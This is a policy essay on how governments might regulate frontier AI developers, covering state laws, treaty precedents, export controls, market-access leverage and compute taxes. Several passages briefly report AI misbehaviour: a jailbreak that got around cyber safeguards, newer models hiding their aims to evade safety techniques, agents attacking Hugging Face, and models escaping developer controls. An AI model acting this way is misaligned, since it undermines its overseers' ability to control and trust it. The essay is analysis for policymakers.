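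California gives developers far more discretion. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, when a model's capabilities would require extra safeguards, and how it protects the model from theft. The statute does not set a required level of safety. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore comply more easily if its promises are modest. But California also covers something that the Council of Europe's convention may not, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

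California has also enacted an incident-reporting duty like the one in the hypothetical treaty. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts if the model evades its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it.

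The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but an insurer or hospital cannot use the summary to judge a particular developer.

New York's law became much weaker between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%. Legislation to implement a treaty would go through the same kind of bargaining.

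China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document, assessors should try at least 1,000 test questions and expect acceptable answers to at least 90%. Much of this concerns political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights, and much less concerns catastrophic accidents. Like the Council of Europe's convention, the rules exclude research and development that a company has not offered to the public. China may therefore not be testing for the risks that worry Western safety researchers, although it could use the same licensing process to do so.

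### Is the fine large enough to matter?

OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.005% of that. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, with revenue just above $500 million, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% of revenue would be $600 million on annual revenue of $20 billion.

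Suppose that finishing a required evaluation would delay a product and cost the developer $50 million in profit. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that loss even if it were certain. A $600 million fine would outweigh it if the chance of having to pay exceeded about 8%. Both fines are maximum amounts, and a regulator would rarely impose them for a single missed evaluation.

A developer that sells to banks and governments may care more about a public finding that it lied about safety than about a fine. Each violation can also bring a separate penalty, and in the EU the Commission's power to take a model off the market could cost a developer more than any fine. Still, the American statutes depend heavily on companies wanting to obey them. The gap between American and European penalties also gives a company with limited legal staff a reason to put European compliance first.

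### Could Washington override the states?

The American duties come from state law, which Congress can override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also put some federal broadband funding at risk for states that kept such laws.

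An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Developers must comply with a state law unless the task force persuades a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation that would override state laws it considered unduly burdensome.

Some federal bills would go much further than the states have. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. By early October 2026 Congress had enacted neither a national safety law for frontier developers nor a ban on state safety laws. If it passed the ban without the national law, the companies would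 lose their main direct duties in their home state, and the United States' signature on the convention would not replace those duties.

### A treaty that does reach private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, shows how deeply a treaty can affect private industry. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them are also used in ordinary products such as plastics, pesticides and ink. Governments therefore had to find a way to monitor commercial factories without closing them.

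The Chemical Weapons Convention's obligations to legislate are much more definite than the AI convention's. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that parties must pass the necessary laws, especially criminal ones, and tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international agency, what they have done. They must also regulate companies that handle the relevant chemicals to ensure that the chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, to chemicals such as phosgene, which industry makes in large quantities.

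A company first encounters the Chemical Weapons Convention through its own government. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets the government demand information from companies and makes it an offence to withhold it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero must also report to Parliament on how the law is working, most recently in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

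The government then sends the information to the OPCW, because every party must make annual declarations about relevant chemicals and facilities. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) tracks whether governments have filed them. OPCW inspectors can visit declared plants to check that the chemicals and equipment match the declarations. They must give the government at least 48 hours' notice for a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals and 120 hours for one that handles Schedule 3 chemicals. National law requires the company to let them in, but they work for an international body, and the AI convention provides for no comparable inspectors.

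Countries also had a commercial reason to join. From 2000, parties to the treaty could not trade chemicals on its second schedule with countries outside it, so chemical companies in a country that stayed out could lose customers and suppliers.

### How long did governments take?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, but they were slow to write it into national law. In October 2003, more than six years after it entered into force, the parties adopted an action plan to speed up legislation. At the time, only about a third of them said their laws covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025).

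By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had some implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 27 had either passed no law or not reported one. Of the 166, 130 covered all the "initial measures", which include definitions, controls on chemicals, prohibitions, penalties and a national authority. These measures are the minimum for a country that has neither chemical weapons nor declarable plants. All but one of the 193 parties had named a national authority, which suggests that setting up an office is much easier than passing the law it needs.

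Recent progress has been slow. The number of parties with full coverage rose from 118 (OPCW, 2021) to 122 (OPCW, 2022) and 128 (OPCW, 2024). From 2021 to 2025 it rose by an average of three a year. At that pace, the 63 parties without full coverage in 2025 would need another 21 years, and the treaty would be almost fifty years old before every party had the minimum legislation. The comparison with 2003 is less exact because the OPCW adopted new criteria in 2013.

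These figures depend on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 parties answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the status of the others unchanged. Only nine of the 27 parties without reported legislation replied. Some governments told the organisation that they lacked staff or expertise, or had poor records of their own laws. A government may also have all the required laws without enforcing them.

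For frontier AI, the number of countries with national laws would be a poor measure of a treaty's success. The most capable models come from a handful of states, so a treaty could work reasonably well with only a few laws in the right states, but could fail with 150 if the United States or China had none. The OPCW's separate figures for industry are more relevant here. By July 2025, 126 parties had adopted at least one of the additional measures for declarable plants, but some countries that have such plants had yet to report any.

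The United States was itself late. It ratified in April 1997, passed its implementing act in October 1998, and issued the main regulations for industry at the end of 1999. Inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000. Congress also weakened the inspections by allowing the President to refuse one on national security grounds and forbidding inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country.

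Courts can narrow the reach of a law that implements a treaty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. That reading was probably sensible, but a developer accused under a law implementing an AI treaty could make a similar argument, more easily if the treaty were vaguely worded.

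## Can a country influence developers based abroad?

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a national law that binds only local companies would not reach the companies that train the most capable models. Governments of these countries can still make access to their markets conditional on safety, or withhold something developers need, such as advanced chips. They can also join other governments in refusing AI from any country that supervises its developers too loosely.

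### When does a developer follow European rules worldwide?

The EU has gone furthest in making market access conditional on obeying its rules. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the European Commission can now shut a model out of the EU market. This gives foreign developers a reason to obey European rules in Europe. Sometimes a company then finds it simplest to obey them everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect.

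Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, break it down into two decisions. The company first decides whether Europe is still worth serving. If it stays, it can sell the compliant product worldwide or keep a separate version for other markets. Selling one version may lose it some revenue abroad, because the compliant product may be slower, more expensive or less capable. Keeping two versions means paying to develop and maintain both. Put simply, the company complies worldwide when

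profit lost abroad by selling the compliant version < cost of keeping a second version

Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from Europe. The table uses invented costs for three possible European rules.

| European rule | Cost of complying in Europe | Profit lost by complying elsewhere | Cost of a second version | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change how the model is trained | $100m | $150m | $400m | Comply worldwide |
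| Show users a notice | $5m | $20m | $1m | Make a regional version |
| Remove the most popular feature | $1.2bn | $5bn | $50m | Leave Europe |

Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that make worldwide compliance more likely. First, the regulated market is large and multinational companies serve it. Second, its rules are stricter than other countries' on at least some points. Third, the regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Fourth, demand and supply in that market fall little when a rule raises a product's price or lowers its quality. Fifth, making separate versions of a product for different markets is expensive.

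Frontier AI meets the market condition fairly well. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and a few multinationals dominate the industry. The cost of keeping a separate version for Europe depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would train a second one just to avoid a European requirement. A safety evaluation done for the EU costs almost nothing to extend to other markets, because the results describe the same model wherever the developer sells it. But a developer can easily show an on-screen notice only to European users, and can restrict a filter that blocks dangerous requests in much the same way.

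European rules are therefore more likely to change how developers build and test models than how their products behave outside Europe. But the AI Act's main duties apply only once a developer places its model on the EU market. A developer could use a new model internally, or sell it in the United States first, and comply with the Act later.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a mixed precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere, though the GDPR guarantees neither to Americans at home. But enforcement was slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

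### Delayed and reduced releases

Developers have also kept products out of Europe or sold reduced versions there. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK relative to the United States, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian news article. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding 26% of its releases in the EU.

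Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The UK has similar law, so the strictness of the written rules cannot explain the whole difference. The institute attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's point about regulatory expertise, since a developer can adapt to a strict rule more easily than to an unclear one.

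Meta has limited some products in Europe and withheld others. It launched its AI assistant there in March 2025, long after the American launch, and at first offered only text features. A month later, it excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text.

These cases show that developers will not always adapt their products to Europe, but few of them amount to leaving the European market. Most releases in the study reached the EU without a recorded delay, and some delays were short, such as the 71 days for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app. The AI Act is also too recent for the study to show much about its effects.

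A delay can be useful if the developer spends it testing the model, but one caused by a dispute over personal data mostly means that Europeans get the same model later, with no less risk of a serious accident.

### Withholding chips

Frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and the supply chain for these chips depends on a few companies. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can apply to a manufacturer in Taiwan.

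The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. It has done this fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. In April 2025, the department told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. That August, the government agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

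These controls were meant to slow Chinese AI development, not to make it safer. Chinese developers could not obtain more chips by testing their models more carefully, so the controls gave them no incentive to do so. A government could instead promise licences to developers in countries with adequate safety laws. The H20 deal suggests that Washington is willing to bargain over licences, but might accept payment instead of safety measures.

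Few countries control an essential part of the supply chain, and those that do cannot use that control freely. The Netherlands could hardly stop supplying the factories that serve American developers without hurting ASML and inviting retaliation. Developers can also rent computing power abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to such remote access. In the longer term, a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make its own.

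### The American order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter against an American developer. The letter did not restrict Anthropic's chips or anything else it needed for training. It imposed a licence requirement on two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

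The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

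The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if it amounts to a "release". Harvard Law Review objects that someone who sends a prompt to Fable never sees its weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to all foreigners. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but says the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

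The government first let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity it found, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

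The United States obtained these commitments in 18 days, without a new statute. It could do so because it was Anthropic's home state and could cut the company off from its customers everywhere. No foreign government has comparable power over Anthropic. Customers abroad lost access to both models because of a decision their own governments had no say in.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

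*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify countries, not companies or models. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

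A developer in an uncertified country would lose customers, and perhaps suppliers, because of its own government's failure. It would have a reason to lobby for stricter regulation at home. National regulators would still deal with the developers, so a government would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal its companies' secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

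Governments are often reluctant to punish each other, because each would rather leave the burden to another. The most original part of Trager and colleagues' proposal addresses this by making the import and export bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate.

Certification would also make regulatory arbitrage, moving all or part of a business to wherever the rules are weakest, less attractive. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose access to the markets of certified ones. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against that of fragmentation, in which every country has different rules. This trade-off may push countries with similar interests to form clubs, though Lancieri expects the stakes of the AI race to make agreement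 difficult.

### Trade bans in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade in a similar way. Twenty-four countries and the European Community initially signed it. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members stopped importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990. In 1993 they stopped exporting those chemicals to non-members and banned imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

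The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The trade bans probably helped, especially with exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. But the richer members also set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined only after that. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. No one can say how many countries would have joined because of the bans alone.

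An AI club would have more trouble identifying what to ban. A laboratory can detect the chemicals in a refrigerator, but nobody can look at a car and tell which AI model helped design it. The protocol's members had the same problem with electronics that had been cleaned with the chemicals but no longer contained any. They considered banning such products from non-members, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would therefore work best if it covered only AI services, not products made with them.

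### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on publicity instead of trade bans. The G7 founded this intergovernmental body in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also sets standards against terrorist financing. It reviews national laws and their enforcement, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan. Its standards are not legally binding, and the grey list carries no formal sanctions.

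Banks impose much of the penalty. The political scientist Julia Morse, in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), finds that they treat a listing as a sign of risk and move business away from the country, which pressures its government to change the law. In earlier statistical work, she found that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. South Africa was added to the list in February 2023 and stayed on it for 32 months.

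A similar list for AI could name countries that supervise their developers badly. Hospitals, banks and insurers might demand more evidence before relying on a model from a listed country. Governments would not have to trace AI through supply chains, because each buyer would decide how much risk to accept. But buyers would have to trust the list and have a reason to act on it. Banks avoid listed countries partly because regulators may punish them for handling dirty money, while a company that buys an unsafe AI model may face no penalty.

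The FATF has also had more influence over countries that need foreign banks than over the United States, which is at the centre of the financial system. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it has never put the country on its grey list. An AI list would have the same difficulty with the United States and China, whose developers matter most.

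### Could middle powers pool their markets?

In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers combine their markets and let developers sell there only if they accept pre-release safety testing and independent audits. They named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible participants, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

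Pooling would strengthen several of the conditions for a Brussels effect. These countries produce a little under 30% of the world's output, compared with less than a fifth for the EU alone, so a developer would lose more by leaving them. It could also meet one set of rules instead of several. Shared facilities would help provide the expertise that many of these governments lack. But the coalition's share of world output would be much smaller than the two-thirds share of consumption that the Montreal Protocol required at the start.

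Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that countries without frontier developers have another source of influence in their deployers, the local businesses that adapt foreign models for particular uses. A government can regulate these businesses without help from abroad. There are many of them, few have much market power, and those that follow the rules want the regulator to catch rivals that don't. Deployers would also benefit from regulation of the developers whose models they use, because it would give them safer models and someone to share liability with.

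A state could, for example, forbid its hospitals from using a model that no independent laboratory has tested. The hospitals would act as intermediaries and press the developer to have the model tested. This could work well for mistakes in medical advice, but it would do little about an accident during training or a criminal who uses the model from another country.

For risks that deployers cannot control, Hacker and colleagues recommend working together through international standards bodies. These bodies usually give each national body one vote, so small countries have more influence there than they would by legislating alone. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows the relevant standards can be presumed to comply with the law, so an influential standard can affect access to the whole EU market.

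### Dependence and retaliation

A country can credibly threaten to exclude a model only if it can manage without it. Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned an AI image generator in early 2026 over sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The generator was Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. While other governments opened investigations, xAI's sister company X blocked some of the edits worldwide and others only where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia could easily do without a tool for making such pictures, but it would be much harder to switch off a model that hospitals, banks and ministries used every day.

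Testing before release avoids part of this problem, because a government can refuse a new model while its hospitals go on using the old one. Refusal then delays access to the new model, which does more harm if competitors elsewhere already have it. Dependence also gives Washington leverage over other countries, as the order against Anthropic showed. Washington can cut off foreign customers much faster than a coalition of middle powers could agree to exclude an American developer.

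The United States might also retaliate through trade. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August, he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A coalition would be harder to punish than Canada alone, and its members supply things that American developers need, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. But the United States could offer one member a better deal for dropping the rules, and the coalition might soon lose members unless it penalized countries for staying outside, as the Montreal Protocol does.

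### Would developers move?

Relocation is less of a threat to conditional market access, because the rules apply to anyone who sells in the country. OpenAI would gain nothing under the AI Act by moving from California to Singapore. Siegmann and Anderljung also think consumers are unlikely to leave the EU to escape its AI rules. Some businesses that use AI might leave, although they would be more likely to build their next factory elsewhere than to close an existing one.

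Siegmann and Anderljung warn, however, that research would probably move abroad if the EU regulated it even when the resulting model wasn't sold in Europe. That risk matters less to India or South Africa, which have little frontier research to lose, than to France, which has Mistral, or the UK, which has Google DeepMind. A rule against dangerous training runs would have to apply before there was anything to sell, so a developer could escape it by training in a country without the same rule.

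## Can taxes, permits, subsidies and government contracts change what a developer does?

A government can influence developers without ordering them to be safe. It can tax risk or computing power, sell a limited number of permits, pay for safety work, offer legal protection to companies that pass an audit, or refuse to buy from companies that don't meet its terms. Each method depends on a measurement, and developers will respond to whatever is measured.

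| Instrument | What it puts a price on | Who measures it | How a developer could satisfy it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk charge | Expected harm to other people | Government risk assessors | Do better on the assessors' tests while the real risk stays the same |
| Compute tax | Arithmetic operations used in training | Data centre operators and the tax authority | Get the same capability from fewer operations, or train abroad |
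| Tradable compute permits | The same operations, up to a fixed total | Data centre operators and a permit registry | The same, or buy other developers' permits |
| Safety subsidy | Spending on safety | A tax or grant office | Relabel ordinary product work as safety research |
| Safe harbour | Exposure to lawsuits | An auditor | Pass an undemanding audit and do nothing more |
| Government contract | The government's business | Procurement officers | Sell the government a special version |

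### Charging for harm to other people

In the cost model, a developer that spends *x* on safety expects to pay for only a share *s* of the expected harm, p(x)·H. The rest, (1−s)·p(x)·H, falls on other people. If the government charges the developer exactly that amount each year, the developer's costs become

x + s·p(x)·H + (1−s)·p(x)·H = x + p(x)·H

The share *s* has dropped out, so the developer now spends as much on safety as if it bore all the harm itself. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920.

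In the earlier example with invented numbers, a developer with *s* = 0.1 spent about $35 million on safety and left a yearly risk of 0.5%. It would owe a charge of $450 million. If it spent $150 million instead, the risk would fall to 0.05% and the charge to $45 million. The extra $115 million would reduce the charge by $405 million and the developer's expected damages by $45 million.

The charge works because it falls as the developer becomes safer. A flat fee of $450 million a year would raise the same revenue from the careless developer but give it no reason to change, because more testing would not lower the fee. The government therefore has to estimate *p* for each developer, and how much *p* falls when the developer does more safety work.

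Nobody can yet do this reliably. Accident records are little help when accidents are rare. A developer with a 0.5% yearly risk of an accident has a 95% chance of going ten years without one. A developer with a tenth of that risk has a 99.5% chance, so ten years without an accident would barely distinguish the two. Assessors would have to rely on tests, which may be getting less reliable. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors that its newer models can get around some safety techniques more easily, sometimes by hiding what they are trying to do. It said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

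Assessors also need the developer's help. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California state senator's website, the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR's findings may still be right, but a tax authority could hardly let a company supply the tools used to calculate its tax bill.

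A rough estimate of *p* might still be better than none. If the government in the example thought the risk was a tenth of its true level, it would set the charge too low, and the developer would spend about $67 million on safety and leave a risk of 0.26%. If it thought the risk was ten times its true level, the developer would spend about $260 million and leave almost no risk. Counting safety spending and expected harm together, the underestimate costs society about $130 million a year and the overestimate about $66 million. This favors setting the charge high when in doubt, though a high charge could stop a developer from building something useful.

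The calculation assumes that only genuine safety work lowers the charge. If a developer can also lower it by training its models just to pass the assessors' tests, a higher charge gives the developer more reason to do that too.

### Should a government set the price or the quantity?

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is much easier to measure than risk. A government could tax each operation, or issue permits for a fixed total and let developers trade them. With a tax, the government knows the price in advance but not how much compute developers will use, and with permits the reverse is true.

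Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the standard rule for choosing. It applies when the government is unsure how much developers would lose by cutting back. Let *b* be how fast the harm from one more unit of compute rises as the total grows, and *c* how fast the value of one more unit to developers falls. If σ² is the variance of the government's error about that value, the expected advantage of a tax over permits is

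σ²·(c − b) / 2c²

A tax is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and permits are better when *b* is larger.

For example, suppose a government expects the hundredth unit of compute to be worth $100 million to developers and to do $100 million of harm. Each extra unit is worth $1 million less than the one before (*c* = 1). The government would expect the same result from a tax of $100 million a unit as from issuing 100 permits. If the hundredth unit turns out to be worth $200 million, developers will expand to 200 units under the tax but stay at 100 under the permits, and the price of a permit will double. The table shows how much each choice costs society compared with the best total.

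| Rise in harm with each further unit (*b*) | Best total | Loss with the tax | Loss with permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 units | None | $5bn |
| $1m | 150 units | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| $4m | 120 units | $16bn | $1bn |

Whether AI is more like the top or the bottom row depends on the harm. Fraud and spam probably increase gradually as models improve, which favours a tax. But if models above some level of capability could escape their developers' control or help someone make a pathogen, the harm would rise steeply near that level, and a tax that was slightly too low could be disastrous.

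Uncertainty about where the dangerous level lies doesn't by itself affect the choice between a tax and permits, because a mistake about harm alone causes the same loss under either. It matters if mistakes about harm and value tend to occur together. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that permits do better when restraint turns out to be most expensive when it is most needed. This is probably true of AI, since a capability such as finding software flaws makes a model both valuable and dangerous. For catastrophic risks, Weitzman's rule therefore favours permits.

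If permits can be traded, however, one developer could buy half of them and train a single enormous model, which might be far more dangerous than fifty small models trained with the same number of permits. The government would also have to limit the size of each training run, and that limit would be direct regulation.

Compute taxes and compute permits also share a weakness, because the number of operations is a poor measure of how careful a developer was. Neither instrument rewards safety testing, and both make it more expensive unless the government exempts the compute used for it. Curl and Rozenshtein treat this kind of bluntness as a general drawback of intervening early in the supply chain. Developers can also learn to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level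 of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would end up allowing models that would have needed eight times as much compute when the cap was set.

### What sulphur dioxide trading had that AI lacks

The best-known permit market began in the United States in 1995. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations was causing acid rain, and in 1990 Congress decided to cut the stations' emissions to about half their 1980 level. Each station needed one allowance for every ton it emitted. A station that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell spare allowances to one that couldn't. The 110 dirtiest stations joined first, and nearly all large fossil-fuel stations followed in 2000.

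*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that SO2 emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Estimates of how much cheaper trading was than conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%. Railway deregulation also contributed to these results by making it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

Every plant had to have monitors that continuously measured the gas in its chimneys. A plant that emitted more than its allowances covered paid $2,000 for each extra ton, when an allowance usually cost less than $200. Almost all plants complied. A plant could install a scrubber, burn cleaner coal or run for fewer hours, and the regulator didn't need to know which, because the monitors measured its emissions.

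Even a ton of sulphur dioxide was an imperfect unit, because it does more damage upwind of a city than over the ocean. Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller (2018) compared actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which each plant kept to its own allocation. They found that trading saved about $210 million compared with a uniform standard. But it also shifted emissions to places where they hurt more people, so health damage was about $2.4 billion higher than without trading, though the programme as a whole still did far more good than harm.

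A pollution tax can be charged per ton emitted, but AI risk has no comparable unit. Computing operations can be counted, but they measure what goes into a model rather than the risk it creates. Taxing them would be like taxing the coal a power station burns, which would charge a plant with a scrubber as much as one without. A usable unit for AI would have to fall when a developer made its model safer, stay the same when the developer only made the model look safer, and mean roughly the same thing at every company. Test scores don't yet meet these conditions, and serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure.

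### Paying for safety work

With a subsidy, the government doesn't need to estimate *p* because it pays for the safety work directly. In the example, the 90% subsidy that corrects the incentive of a developer with *s* = 0.1 would cost the government about $135 million a year, even though the developer could have afforded the work without it.

Deciding what counts as safety work is the hard part. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful but also makes it a better product, and the developer would have done it anyway. Companies also relabel spending when it pays. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) studied a Chinese tax cut for companies that spent enough on research and development, and estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research spending companies reported.

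A government could avoid some of these problems by paying people outside the company. For example, it could fund independent testers and buy them the kind of computing credits that METR had to accept from OpenAI. Every developer could also use the results, which matters because a company has little reason to pay for safety research that helps its competitors just as much.

### California's safe harbour that wasn't

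A safe harbour, which reduces a company's legal liability if it meets a stated standard, is like a subsidy. California came close to creating one for AI with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

The protection changed several times before then, as the earlier drafts preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the first, California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which could defeat the claim. The next draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Later drafts dropped both protections and proposed a state commission to set standards instead. In July 2026 the bill still included an "advanced safety standard"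 for systems well above the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the advanced standard. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer with such an audit can still lose the case, and failing to meet a standard doesn't make a developer liable.

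The cost model shows how much the certification standard mattered in the earlier drafts. With *s* = 0.1, the developer in the example expects to pay about $85 million a year, $35 million for safety and $50 million in damages. If a certificate removed all its liability, it would accept any certification costing less than $85 million. A certifier that required $80 million of safety work would cut the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. But if the certifier required only $10 million of paperwork, the developer would do the paperwork, stop its other safety spending, and let the risk rise to 1%. Under a full safe harbour, a certified developer has no reason to do more than the standard requires.

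California's law avoids that danger but creates a much weaker incentive. An audit may help a careful developer in court, but an auditor's criticisms could help a victim's lawyers, so a developer with something to hide might prefer not to be audited. The audits the law covers check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since California lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, a company that promised little in its framework might pass easily.

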